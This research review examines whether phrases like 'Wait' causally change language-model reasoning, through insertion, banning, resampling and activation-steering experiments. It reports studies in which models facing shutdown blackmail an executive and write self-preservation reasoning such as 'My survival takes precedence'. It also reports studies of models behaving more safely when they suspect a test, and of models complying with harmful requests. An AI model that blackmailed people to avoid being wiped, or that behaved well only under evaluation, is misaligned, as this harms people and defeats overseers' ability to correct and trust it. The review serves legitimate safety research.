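Tsui tested this in two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each problem, Tsui recorded the internal activations at the last token of the mistake, once with the mistake in the model's turn and once with it in the user's. The average difference between the two is a direction that separates the model's own text from the user's. Tsui then steered the models by shifting their activations along this direction, towards the state for a user's text.

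Steering helped both models recover from their own mistakes. On the school problems, Llama recovered from 1.9% of its mistakes without steering and 25.8% at a strength of −3, where the minus sign means a shift towards user text. A random direction of the same size left the rate at 1.9%, and steering away from user text reduced it to zero. Qwen's recovery rate rose from 19.0% without steering to 31.4% at −3 and 60.8% at −5.

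Tsui next measured how far "Wait" moved the models along the same direction. On average, the shift was equivalent to a steering strength of −0.09 in Llama and −0.01 in Qwen. Even a strength of −1 had raised Llama's rate only to 3.4% on the school problems, so shifts this small can't explain the word's effect. "Wait" evidently helps in some way other than making the model treat its own words as the user's.

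The result doesn't identify that route, but it counts against the most natural parallel with distanced self-talk. It concerns one direction at one layer of two small models, so "Wait" could still affect how the model treats its own text at a later layer or a few words further on.

### Planted mistakes and natural ones

All the large effects so far come from mistakes that researchers inserted. A model is likely to recognise an inserted mistake if it would never have made that mistake itself, but its own mistakes are more often ones it can't detect.

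Tsui collected errors that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models as a user's text. The models reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the problems. Leaving out olympiad-level problems raised the figure for one source to between 10.5% and 12.5%. By comparison, when planted mistakes were in the user's message, the 14 models recovered from 62% of them in the hardest set and 91% in the easiest.

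Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower limit on the errors that a model had the knowledge to correct, and warns that 64.5% is not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use. The test with natural errors only moved the error to the user's message, so it does not measure whether "Wait" would help models correct those errors. If a model cannot correct most of them even when a user presents them, adding "Wait" is unlikely to help with many.

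There is another difference between the laboratory and ordinary use. Let e be the share of finished answers that are wrong, f the share of wrong answers that a second look repairs, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. The gain from adding "Wait" to every answer is then

e × f − (1 − e) × s.

With planted mistakes, e is 1 and the second term disappears, so the word can't lower accuracy. In ordinary use it can, because some of the model's answers are already right. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a second look corrects 8% of its wrong answers and makes 2% of its right ones wrong. The gain is 0.2 × 0.08 − 0.8 × 0.02 = 0. These numbers are invented, but they show how a word that leads a model to correct many planted mistakes can leave overall accuracy unchanged.

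### Appending "Wait" to lengthen reasoning

The best-known use of "Wait" dates from early 2025. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had fine-tuned a model to write reasoning traces. To make it reason for longer, they appended "Wait" whenever it was about to stop and let it continue. Researchers call this budget forcing because it makes the model use a chosen amount of text. Kou and colleagues describe a version that repeats the insertion up to six times and also tries "Hmm" and "Alternatively".

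In Tsui's tests on planted mistakes, the word alone brought some models up to the level of their reasoning counterparts. Qwen3-14B with its reasoning turned off went from 11.7% to 86.8%, compared with 84.3% when it reasoned. DeepSeek-V3 went from 56.7% to 90.2%, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.8%. At the time, the practice looked like an easy way to turn extra computation into better answers. More specifically, the extra text helped because these models were able to correct the mistake but often didn't do so without the word.

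The gains were smaller and less reliable in experiments without planted mistakes. For example, the triggered reconsideration described earlier helped two models and hurt a third.

Appending "Wait" also changes less in reasoning models, because many of them write the word unprompted. When Tsui placed a mistake in QwQ-32B's own turn on school problems, the first word the model wrote was "Wait," in 72.5% of cases. An appended "Wait" then mostly repeats what the model would have written anyway, or prompts another check after the model has already done one.

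### Banning the words

If "wait" and similar words are necessary for good reasoning, banning them should reduce accuracy. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, using a method called NoWait. They used 32 runs of QwQ-32B on competition problems to compile a list of 17 words that often mark a change of course. They then made it practically impossible for a model to choose any form of these words when generating each token.

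The table shows accuracy on three sets of competition problems, without and with the ban. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 are the harder sets.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | −16% to −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | −23% to −28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | −13% to −16% |

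The traces became shorter in every case, and accuracy stayed about the same. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points, and none of the AIME differences is larger than that. Some of the small gains may also come from the shorter traces, because an answer that reached the 32,768-token limit counted as wrong.

Leaving out most of the reasoning did much more harm. A prompt designed to make QwQ-32B skip its reasoning reduced its accuracy on AIME 2025 from 66.7% to 40.0%, so the model's performance evidently depends far more on the working in its trace than on the listed words.

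The ban lowered some models' scores. Two models that reason about images lost 0.1 to 7.3 points on four tests, while their traces became 21% to 60% shorter. Smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by imitating the traces of larger ones, lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest such models depend more on the form of the traces they imitated. This is plausible because a model that has learned to check its work mainly after "wait" may check less if it can't write the word.

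NoWait is also an imprecise way to study self-framing phrases, because its list of suppressed words includes "but", "another", "now" and "any", which have many uses besides commenting on one's own reasoning. The results therefore measure the effect of suppressing the whole list and can't show what happens when only "wait" is suppressed.

#### Checking in other words

The ban did not stop all checking. In one example from Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B without the ban worked through essentially the same algebra five times, making remarks like "let me check again". With the ban, it discarded a false solution once and tested the final one in both original equations.

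Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, banned about 30 words, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe", "perhaps" and even "I", in two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. A separate model judged whether each response still checked or reconsidered anything. On school maths problems, almost all of the larger model's responses that had contained such checks kept them under the ban. In one response, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and corrected its answer, without using any banned word.

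Yu and colleagues also included a control that Wang and colleagues lacked. Because any ban disturbs a model's writing, they compared banning the reflective words with banning random words or equally common words. On all four tests and with both models, accuracy was 0.1 to 4.5 points higher with the reflective words banned than with either of the other lists banned. For example, on a set of hard reasoning tasks, the larger model scored 63.7% with no ban, 66.0% without the reflective words, 61.5% without the random words and 64.9% without the equally common ones. However, the random list contained "first", "total", "value" and "result", which are hard to do without in a calculation, so the comparison with that list shows only that the reflective words are easier to spare than words like these.

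Compared with no ban, the results were mixed. The smaller model fell from 15.1% to 10.1% on AIME 2024 and from 78.6% to 75.6% on the school problems, while the larger one gained on three tests and lost 1.7 points on the fourth. The larger model's gain on AIME 2024 seems to conflict with the losses that Wang and colleagues found in models trained by imitation. The length limit may explain this. Yu and colleagues stopped every response at 4,096 tokens, whereas the large models in the NoWait study averaged 12,700 to 16,300 tokens per AIME problem. With such a tight limit, shortening a trace gives the model a better chance of reaching an answer.

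Two gentler methods suggest that part of the accuracy loss from banning a word comes from the ban itself rather than from the shorter output. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) blocks "wait" only where the model gives it a low probability, which is mostly where the model would go on to confirm what it already had. This shortened the output and maintained accuracy, and the model could still use other words to introduce the checks that mattered. *ReflCtrl*, which reduces reflection by steering the model's activations, lost less accuracy than NoWait at a similar output length.

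#### Models that never learned the word

Banning a word tests a model that has already learned to use it, so a model that never had the word is a cleaner test of whether reasoning needs it. Kou and colleagues examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from base models without "wait". The training raised accuracy on a standard set of maths problems by a median of 42.9 points, and 17 of the models still hardly ever wrote the word. One of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, went from 10.8% to 91.4% and used "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Kou and colleagues trained three of the models themselves, and in those they looked for substitutes such as "hmm" or "let me check". They found practically none, although "however" was common.

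They also trained a small model to use the word, with 512 correct traces in which sentences opened with "Wait". The model then wrote it 7.5 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it had stopped using the word entirely, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word could have disappeared because of pressure to write shorter answers, but it also disappeared when they allowed the model to write longer ones.

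Reinforcement learning doesn't always remove "wait", though. OLMo-3's base model already used the word often, and one form of reinforcement learning raised its rate from about 5 to about 13 per thousand tokens while accuracy rose from 52% to 85%. Rewarding correct answers can evidently strengthen or weaken the habit, depending on the starting model and the details of training.

The word "wait" can cause a model to recheck its work without being necessary for rechecking. Inserting a phrase tests whether it is enough to change what follows, while banning it tests whether the same result can occur without it. If a phrase has substitutes, inserting it can have an effect even though the model can do without it, just as a person who is woken by an alarm clock may still get up on time without one. The success of models without "wait" therefore doesn't show that the word has no effect when a model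 does write it.

### Words of care and confidence

Most of the words in these experiments express doubt, and the effects vary even among these. In OLMo-3, "Hmm" produced fewer apparent revisions than "Wait". None of the experiments inserts "carefully" or "I am sure of this", so they don't show whether a model makes fewer mistakes after writing that it is being careful, or checks its work less after writing that it is confident. Yu and colleagues banned "maybe" and "perhaps", but along with so many other words that the effect of tentative wording can't be isolated.

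The findings on "Wait" may not extend to such phrases. "Wait" interrupts the text at a particular place and points to what came just before it, whereas "I will do this carefully" doesn't point to any specific part of the text. In other experiments, sentences that researchers wrote by hand have also had weak effects on models' decisions. The opening words of an answer can affect whether a model refuses a request, but a phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" begins the refusal rather than just describing how the model will work.

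Yu and colleagues came closest to testing tone when they replaced the ban with an instruction to reason "using formal, objective language only" and avoid the listed words. On the school problems, many of the larger model's responses then contained no checking, and its accuracy fell from 91.2% to 87.7%, compared with 89.5% under the ban. On the hard reasoning tasks, the smaller model improved from 28.0% to 33.1%. The instruction did not reliably remove the listed words, and "wait" became more frequent on one test. A request for a different tone can therefore change how much a model checks, but the request comes from the user, so it is not a self-framing phrase.

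## Experiments that resample or transplant parts of the reasoning

In resampling experiments, the model writes both the sentence under study and the alternatives to it, whereas experiments that insert or ban "wait" test a word the researcher chose. Sentences in which the model makes or reconsiders a plan often change the outcome of resampling, but a sentence in which it declares a motive can have almost no effect. Researchers disagree about how much statements such as "this may be a test" affect the outcome.

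### How to measure the importance of a sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) pick one sentence in a finished reasoning trace and have the model continue from the end of that sentence 100 times. Then they have it continue another 100 times from just before the sentence, so that it writes a new one in its place.

Some of the new sentences just restate the original, so they can't be used to learn how the trace would have gone without it. To remove them, Bogdan and colleagues use a second model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They keep a continuation only if its new sentence is less similar to the original than the median pair of sentences in their data. This leaves two sets of final answers, one from continuations with the original sentence and one from continuations with a sentence that means something different.

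The importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets. If P(x) is the share of continuations without the sentence that end in outcome x, and Q(x) is the share with it, then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.

One problem in the study asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model begins by multiplying five digits by four bits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Suppose the model reaches 19 in 50% of continuations without the sentence "Wait, does the leading digit need all four bits?" and in 80% with it, and answers 20 in the rest. The sentence and percentages are invented. The divergence is

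0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.2) ≈ −0.235 + 0.458 ≈ 0.22.

If the sentence had raised the share of right answers only from 50% to 52%, the divergence would be about 0.0008.

The measure has no sign, so an important sentence isn't necessarily a helpful one. A sentence that lowered the share of right answers from 50% to 20% would also score 0.22. The measure also applies to the whole sentence, so in the example, the entire effect could come from the mention of the leading digit rather than from "Wait".

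### Which sentences matter in mathematical reasoning

Bogdan and colleagues applied this measure to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They chose ten hard maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences, and another model classified each sentence by its function.

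Sentences that made a plan or managed uncertainty were the most important. The uncertainty group covers expressions of confusion, re-evaluation and backtracking, so it includes many self-framing phrases. Sentences that recalled a fact or carried out a calculation mattered less.

A simpler method, in which researchers stop the model after each sentence and make it answer at once, gives a different ranking, with calculations changing the answer most. The two results are compatible. A calculation supplies a number that the answer needs, but once the model has chosen a method, it may be certain to do that calculation even if the sentence containing it is removed. Resampling therefore attributes the effect to the choice of method.

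Measurements of attention inside the model correlate only weakly with the resampling results. Some attention heads, the components that draw on earlier text, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, which tend to be plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks. However, the attention a sentence received from these heads had a correlation of only 0.22 with its effect on later sentences. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the predictions for later sentences changed. The results had an average correlation of 0.20 with those from resampling. Some of this disagreement is expected, because resampling includes indirect effects as well as the direct ones that blocking attention measures.

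The study supports the idea that reconsidering can change the course of a reasoning trace, whether or not the phrase itself contributes. However, the choice of problems probably makes the sentences in the study more influential than those in everyday use, since no sentence could change the answer to a problem that the model always solves.

### Self-preservation and blackmail

Macar and colleagues used a similar method to test whether a model's stated reason for an action causes the action. Their models played an AI assistant at a consulting firm. The firm's emails revealed that an executive, Kyle, was having an affair and would wipe the assistant at five o'clock. Some models threatened to expose him.

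The researchers tested four open reasoning models, two from Qwen, one from Nvidia and one from DeepSeek. For each model, they took 20 traces that had led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. One model sorted the sentences by type, and another sorted the responses into six strategies, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Removing a sentence once is often not enough, because the model may express the same idea a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling whenever the idea returned and counted the interventions needed before it stopped returning. They call this count the sentence's resilience. They then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never came back.

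Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four interventions. Removing them had almost no effect on the decision, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were only two outcomes and half the continuations ended in blackmail, that divergence would correspond to a change of about two to four percentage points in the blackmail rate.

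Even that may overstate the effect, because two batches of 100 continuations from the same evenly split distribution would have an average divergence of about 0.01 by chance. Values below 0.01 suggest that many continuations ended the same way whatever the model wrote at that point. All the original traces had led to blackmail, so in some of them the model may already have been nearly certain to choose it.

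Planning sentences had more influence in the same traces, so the outcome was not fixed at every point in the reasoning. But one of the paper's examples of a plan is to send Kyle an email making it clear that his affair will be exposed. A sentence like that is almost the blackmail itself, so its influence is unsurprising.

Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences are mostly rationalisations after the fact. The result fits that explanation, but it could also arise because the prompt already supplies the motive. The prompt includes emails about the wipe and instructions to consider what the situation implies for the model's ability to pursue its goals, so a continuation still follows without any sentence about survival. The experiment shows that declaring the motive adds little to such a text, but it doesn't show that the motive plays no part. Macar and colleagues describe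 the result as a null finding and not as definitive evidence. It also concerns only the written text and leaves open the role of internal states, such as the emotion-like activations that other researchers have steered in blackmail scenarios.

### Handwritten and resampled sentences

The same team also added sentences that might discourage the model from blackmail or, in a second scenario, from whistleblowing. These included doubts, pauses, questions, ethical concerns, consequences and alternative courses of action. Several of these are self-framing phrases, so this is one of the most direct tests of whether such phrases affect a decision.

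The researchers wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from another model's traces or from the same model's traces in a different context. For the on-policy sentences, they had the model generate a batch of possible next sentences and kept those closest in meaning to the target, such as doubt.

The off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. The on-policy ones had much larger effects and eliminated the behaviour for some targets. The researchers had chosen the five most influential points in each trace, but randomly chosen points gave similar results.

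Macar and colleagues also examined the 128 characters before and after each insertion to see whether the model changed its plan or ignored the inserted sentence. In the remaining cases, which the table omits, the model only acknowledged the sentence.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no local effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no local effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
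| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

The models ignored resampled sentences less often than handwritten ones, but in the blackmail scenario the plan changed nearly as often after a handwritten sentence as after a resampled one. The large difference in final behaviour must therefore come mainly from what happened later. The models seem to have reacted to the handwritten sentence and then returned to their original plan.

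One possible reason is that the model noticed the inserted text and reverted to its usual behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that some models do this, which can distort experiments of this kind. But style alone probably doesn't explain the result, because sentences from the same model's other traces also had little effect.

The resampled sentences may also have contained more than the target meaning. The researchers selected them by similarity, and a sentence can be similar to an expression of doubt while also including an argument or a decision. To take two invented examples, "Hmm, I'm not sure about this" expresses only doubt, while "But threatening Kyle could backfire, so I should write to the board instead" expresses doubt and also names a different action. A model writing its next sentence in the middle of an email crisis is more likely to produce the second kind because it fits the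 situation.

The on-policy result is still causal, because chance determined which sentence the model wrote. The large effects show that one of the model's own sentences can change its decision, but it is still unclear whether the sentence's tone of doubt is responsible. Researchers could test this by removing the facts and proposals from each resampled sentence while keeping its expression of doubt.

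### Transplanting a trace into another prompt

A transplant moves a longer stretch of reasoning into a different context. Macar and colleagues used this method to study hidden influences. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a claim that a professor thinks the answer is B. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they chose one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first part of that trace into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue it 100 times.

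The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the trace was copied. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it. The hint had apparently influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to go back over a step. "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces with a hint, so its absence can be a sign of outside influence. However, the experiment did not test whether restoring the word would have led the model to resist the hint.

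Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, transplanted reasoning between decisions in a simple game. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. At each step, it reasoned and then moved left, right, up or down.

The researchers combined the prompt from one decision with the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move, then forced the model to choose immediately. Across 396 such pairs, the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning received 60% to 67% of the probability on average at all three lengths. The move from the decision that supplied the prompt received 13% to 17%.

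#### A preference that comes before its announcement

Okcu and colleagues also measured when the model's preference for a move settled. They stopped the model's reasoning at up to 80 points per decision, forced a choice at each, and recorded the probabilities of the four moves. They considered a preference settled once the most likely move stayed the same for the rest of the trace. This happened about halfway through the typical trace, after the most likely move had changed six times on average.

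Of the 1,276 decisions, 753 also had an identifiable sentence in which the model announced its move. The preference had settled before the announcement in all but one of these cases (99.87%). The median lead was 523 tokens.

This seems to conflict with the transplant result. If the model's move is fixed long before it appears in the output, its reasoning might only report a decision made elsewhere. In that case, transplanted reasoning should not be able to redirect the model.

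Both results can be true because the announcement is a small part of the text. The model has usually already written hundreds of tokens about where the walls are and which route is open, and this reasoning can determine the preference before the model announces it. The model had also often named a candidate move before its preference settled, since only 37% of preferences settled before the first such mention.

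The definitions also widen the gap. An announcement had to be a concluding sentence that named the final move, and no later sentence could name a different one, so it was likely to come late. Like the decisive sentences described earlier, settling can be identified only in hindsight, and it doesn't mean that nothing could have changed the preference.

Another experiment shows how easily the model's preferred move could change. The researchers added "Wait, I should double-check this", followed by a sentence saying that the model's second choice was the correct move. They report results for 201 cases in which the model eventually made a different move. The added text always changed the preferred move when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and changed it in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was at least 0.95.

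A neutral sentence that named no move changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases, so most of the effect seems to come from naming a move rather than from the promise to double-check. But this was not a fair test of the promise, because the model had to choose immediately and could not check anything. When "Wait" leads a model to correct a planted error, it works through the text the model writes afterwards.

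Editing the model's activations near the decision was much less effective than editing the text. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. These edits covered only a few layers and methods, so they don't show that the model's internal states are unimportant.

### True and decorative steps

Researchers sometimes divide reasoning into true steps, which affect the outcome, and decorative ones, which don't. The wording of a step doesn't reveal which kind it is. Macar and colleagues found an example when they had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates. When the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the candidate 99% of the time, but writing the sentence barely affected the decision, because the earlier text had already made both the sentence and the rejection likely. Remarks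 that a candidate's previous job was more senior did make rejection more likely.

Much of a trace may be decorative in this sense. This may include the half of the trace that typically came after the preference had settled in the grid game, and the text after the decisive sentence in the traces that Scalena and colleagues studied. Bogdan and colleagues excluded such text from their analysis by ignoring everything after the point where the model gave the same answer in over 98% of continuations.

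Testing one step at a time can still make true steps look decorative. Suppose a model checks a sum twice and either check would catch the error. Removing either check alone changes nothing because the other still catches the error, so each seems decorative, although removing both would leave the answer wrong. Macar and colleagues' measure of resilience partly addresses this problem by following an idea until it no longer returns, but it would miss a second check that uses a different method.

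Small effects can also add up. In the transplants with hidden hints, hardly any sentence changed the answer much on its own, but together the sentences had a large effect. A researcher who tested each sentence separately against a high threshold would have classified most of them as decorative. The same could be true of self-framing phrases that slightly change the course of the reasoning each time they appear.

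### Statements such as "this may be a test"

During safety tests, models sometimes write that the user is probably testing them, which researchers call verbalised evaluation awareness. This worries researchers because a model that behaves better when it identifies a likely test may behave worse in ordinary use. The remark frames the model's situation rather than its way of working, but it raises the same question of whether writing the words changes what the model does.

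Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff's *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (2026) and Aranguri and Bloom's *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026) give conflicting answers about how much evaluation awareness affects model behaviour. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau cite both in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026).

#### Adding the statement

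Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, began the reasoning of 17 models with a remark that the user seemed to be evaluating the model's safety and testing its boundaries, followed by the words "So I should". The share of safe responses to harmful requests rose by 33 percentage points on average.

The effect varied greatly between models. QwQ-32B went from 9% to 96% and Qwen2.5-14B from 3% to 74%, but Qwen2.5-32B rose only from 2% to 9% and DeepSeek-R1 from 1% to 8%. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful response 94.4% of the time even when its reasoning leaned towards refusing the request.

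Fan and colleagues conclude that recognising a test causes safer behaviour, but their opening also mentions safety and boundaries, which are reasons for caution with or without a test. The phrase "So I should" also pushes the model to decide what to do. They did not compare this opening with one that mentioned safety but no test, or one that mentioned a test of something other than safety.

In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) report that, in ordinary traces, Qwen3-32B complied with harmful requests 57% of the time when it wrote that the user was testing its capabilities and 25% when it wrote that the user was testing its safety. These averages come from 52 prompts, and the two kinds of statement were not equally common on each, so some of the difference may reflect the requests rather than the kind of test.

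They then took traces with no mention of a test, replaced one sentence with a short statement about being tested, and generated 50 continuations for each of the 52 prompts. Compliance rates differed by 21.9 points between a statement about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse. The paper is inconsistent about which kind of statement raised compliance, so only the size of the difference is usable. Both statements mention a test, so a difference this large means that "awareness of being tested" is too broad a description of their effect.

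#### Taking the statement away

Zhuang and Aranguri also tried the reverse experiment, removing a statement about a test and letting the model continue from just before it. Qwen3-32B wrote another statement of the same kind in 66% of continuations, often within a sentence or two, so the comparison could not isolate the statement's effect. Zhuang and Aranguri report that Aranguri and Bloom found the statement itself did change compliance in a different model, Kimi K2.5. The findings in the literature may conflict partly because the models differ.

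Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, instead removed the statements by changing the model's internal activity. They identified the neurons in QwQ-32B whose activity changed most when the model mentioned a test, and held thousands of them at the activity level they usually have on other text. The model then almost stopped mentioning tests, and it refused fewer harmful requests.

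The missing mentions of a test explained little of this fall in refusals. On questions where the model mentioned no test with or without the intervention, refusals still fell from 56.5% to 46.4%. Holding random units steady instead reduced them only to 54.5%. Feng and colleagues estimate that the missing text accounted for 4% to 10% of the overall decrease, with intervals that include zero. About half of the decrease came from the direct effect on refusal of the units targeted by the intervention. Mentioning a test therefore seems to be mostly a sign of a state that also promotes refusal.

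However, the estimate depends on how often the model mentions tests. If only a small share of traces contain such statements, removing them can explain only a small share of the total decrease, even if each has a strong effect where it occurs.

QwQ-32B is also the model that went from 9% to 96% safe responses in the experiment by Fan and colleagues. The two findings are compatible. Fan and colleagues show that a strongly worded opening is enough to make the model refuse, while Feng and colleagues show that its refusals in ordinary traces seldom depend on its having mentioned a test. The studies also used different requests, and QwQ-32B had far more room to improve on those used by Fan and colleagues, since it started at only 9%.

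A model can also behave differently in tests when its written reasoning doesn't mention them. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to their Python code more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then resampled the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The models still added type hints more often in tests, by 7.0 percentage points in the main model and 65.3 in a smaller replication. But the researchers had trained this difference into the models, so it might never have depended on the written reasoning.

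The statement also doesn't reliably reflect what the model represents internally. Heidari and colleagues found a direction in the activations of each of six open models that partly separated test prompts from real conversations. Among 1,000 test prompts, though, a prompt's position along that direction hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions. The models seldom mentioned tests, which makes any relationship harder to detect. The wording of the prompt can matter too. According to *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, removing instructions that asked models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated the awareness even in capable models.

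## Steering the internal states behind the phrases

Activation steering changes the internal state that produces a model's text, whereas resampling changes the text itself. Steering can make a model reconsider more or less often, decline more questions, or cheat more on programming tasks. Sometimes the model's words change along with its behavior, but in some cases the behavior changes without the words one would expect.

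### How a steering vector works

To build a steering vector, researchers run a model on two sets of text, such as passages just before it reconsiders and passages where it carries on. They average the activations at a chosen layer over each set and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean activation in condition A − mean activation in condition B.

Later, while the model writes, they add a multiple of this vector to the activation h at that layer:

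h′ = h + αv.

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model towards condition B. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but suppose one had only two, with an average of (3, 1) before reconsidering and (1, 1) elsewhere. The vector would be the difference between them, (2, 0), and adding it with α = 0.5 would turn (1.5, 2) into (2.5, 2).

Any disturbance to a model's internal states can change what it writes, so researchers need to compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steers the events in stories, a random direction lowered the rate of events labelled "social" by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The chosen direction's effect was still much larger after subtracting the random direction's effect, but comparing it only with unsteered output would have given the wrong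 effect size.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses stricter controls. Across 109 settings, the steering vectors had an average effect of 0.124 in the intended direction (interval 0.105 to 0.144). Three kinds of control vectors had almost no effect: random vectors of the same length, vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and random vectors strong enough to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors did. The effect therefore depended on the vector's particular direction, though another direction might have the same effect.

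A vector can also capture something other than the intended concept. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), the average effect was 4.94 standardised units with the original coding of the answers and about zero when the coding was reversed. The steering apparently acted partly on the answer's label rather than its meaning.

Failures to steer are harder to interpret. For example, the edits that barely changed the model's moves in the grid game may have been made at the wrong layer.

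### When words and conduct share a cause

Suppose steering a model towards doubt makes it write "wait" more often and correct more errors. The internal state may have led the model to write "wait", which then led to the corrections, or the state may have produced both separately. The experiment would give the same result either way, because the researcher changed only the state.

A word in the text can affect what a model does next only through the activations the model computes from it. If "wait" makes a model check its work, some internal state must carry that effect. Finding that an internal state drives behavior is therefore not evidence that the words have no effect.

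Steering is informative when it changes a model's conduct but not its phrases, because this shows that the change in conduct did not require a change in wording. It is also informative when only the phrases change, since the new wording was then not enough to change the conduct in that setting.

Researchers can also test whether steering the internal state works without the phrase. Suppose steering raises the share of errors that a model corrects from 30% to 50%. Researchers could repeat the steering while preventing the model from writing "wait". If the rate stayed near 50%, that would show that the word was unnecessary, while a return to 30% would suggest that the effect depended on it. In the earlier experiment on mentions of a test, a similar comparison showed that the missing words explained little of the fall in refusals.

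### The states just before "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for the internal features that make "wait" more or less likely in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They trained a second network, called a crosscoder, to break down the activations of this model and its base model into 32,768 features, of which only a few are active at any moment. For each feature j, they estimated how much the probability of "wait" would change if the feature were switched off:

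m(j) = P("wait") − P("wait" with feature j set to zero).

A feature with a positive score promotes the word, and one with a negative score suppresses it. The researchers examined the 50 features with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.

The promoting features were mostly active on "wait" and "But" in passages where the model backtracked. The suppressing features were more varied. Some were active where the model restarted its reasoning, and others where it was finishing, such as at a final answer.

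Troitskii and colleagues then steered the model with each feature at ten strengths, starting just before the first "wait" in an answer about three prime numbers that add up to 100. Amplifying the features that promote "wait" often produced strings such as "WaitWait", and reducing them made the word disappear. They suspect that these features contribute to the word itself, but are unsure whether the features can trigger any particular kind of reasoning.

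One of the suppressing features sent the model back to its initial approach, and another made it repeatedly state that it did not know. A third made it conclude when amplified and try again when reduced. In one continuation, the model restarted after writing "Let me get back to the main point", without first writing "wait". It could evidently reconsider without that word, though it used another self-framing phrase. These examples all come from a single prompt, so they do not show how often such effects occur.

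A larger test covered 100 maths problems and four features, each added during the first 100 tokens. The typical solution became 21% to 45% longer, but the model did not become noticeably more accurate. Accuracy was 81% without steering, 79% to 84% with the three suppressing features, and 61% with the promoting one.

#### A signal before the word

The state that leads to "wait" can arise well before the word. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied the same reasoning model in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They used GPT-4o to mark where the model backtracked in 300 traces, then built steering vectors from activations at various distances before those points. The most effective vectors came from 8 to 13 tokens earlier, usually around the start of the preceding sentence.

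Adding such a vector made "wait" and "hmm" more frequent. It had a much larger effect than several alternatives, including random noise and vectors built from other kinds of reasoning steps. Noise alone also made "wait" somewhat more frequent, so even measurements of this word need a control.

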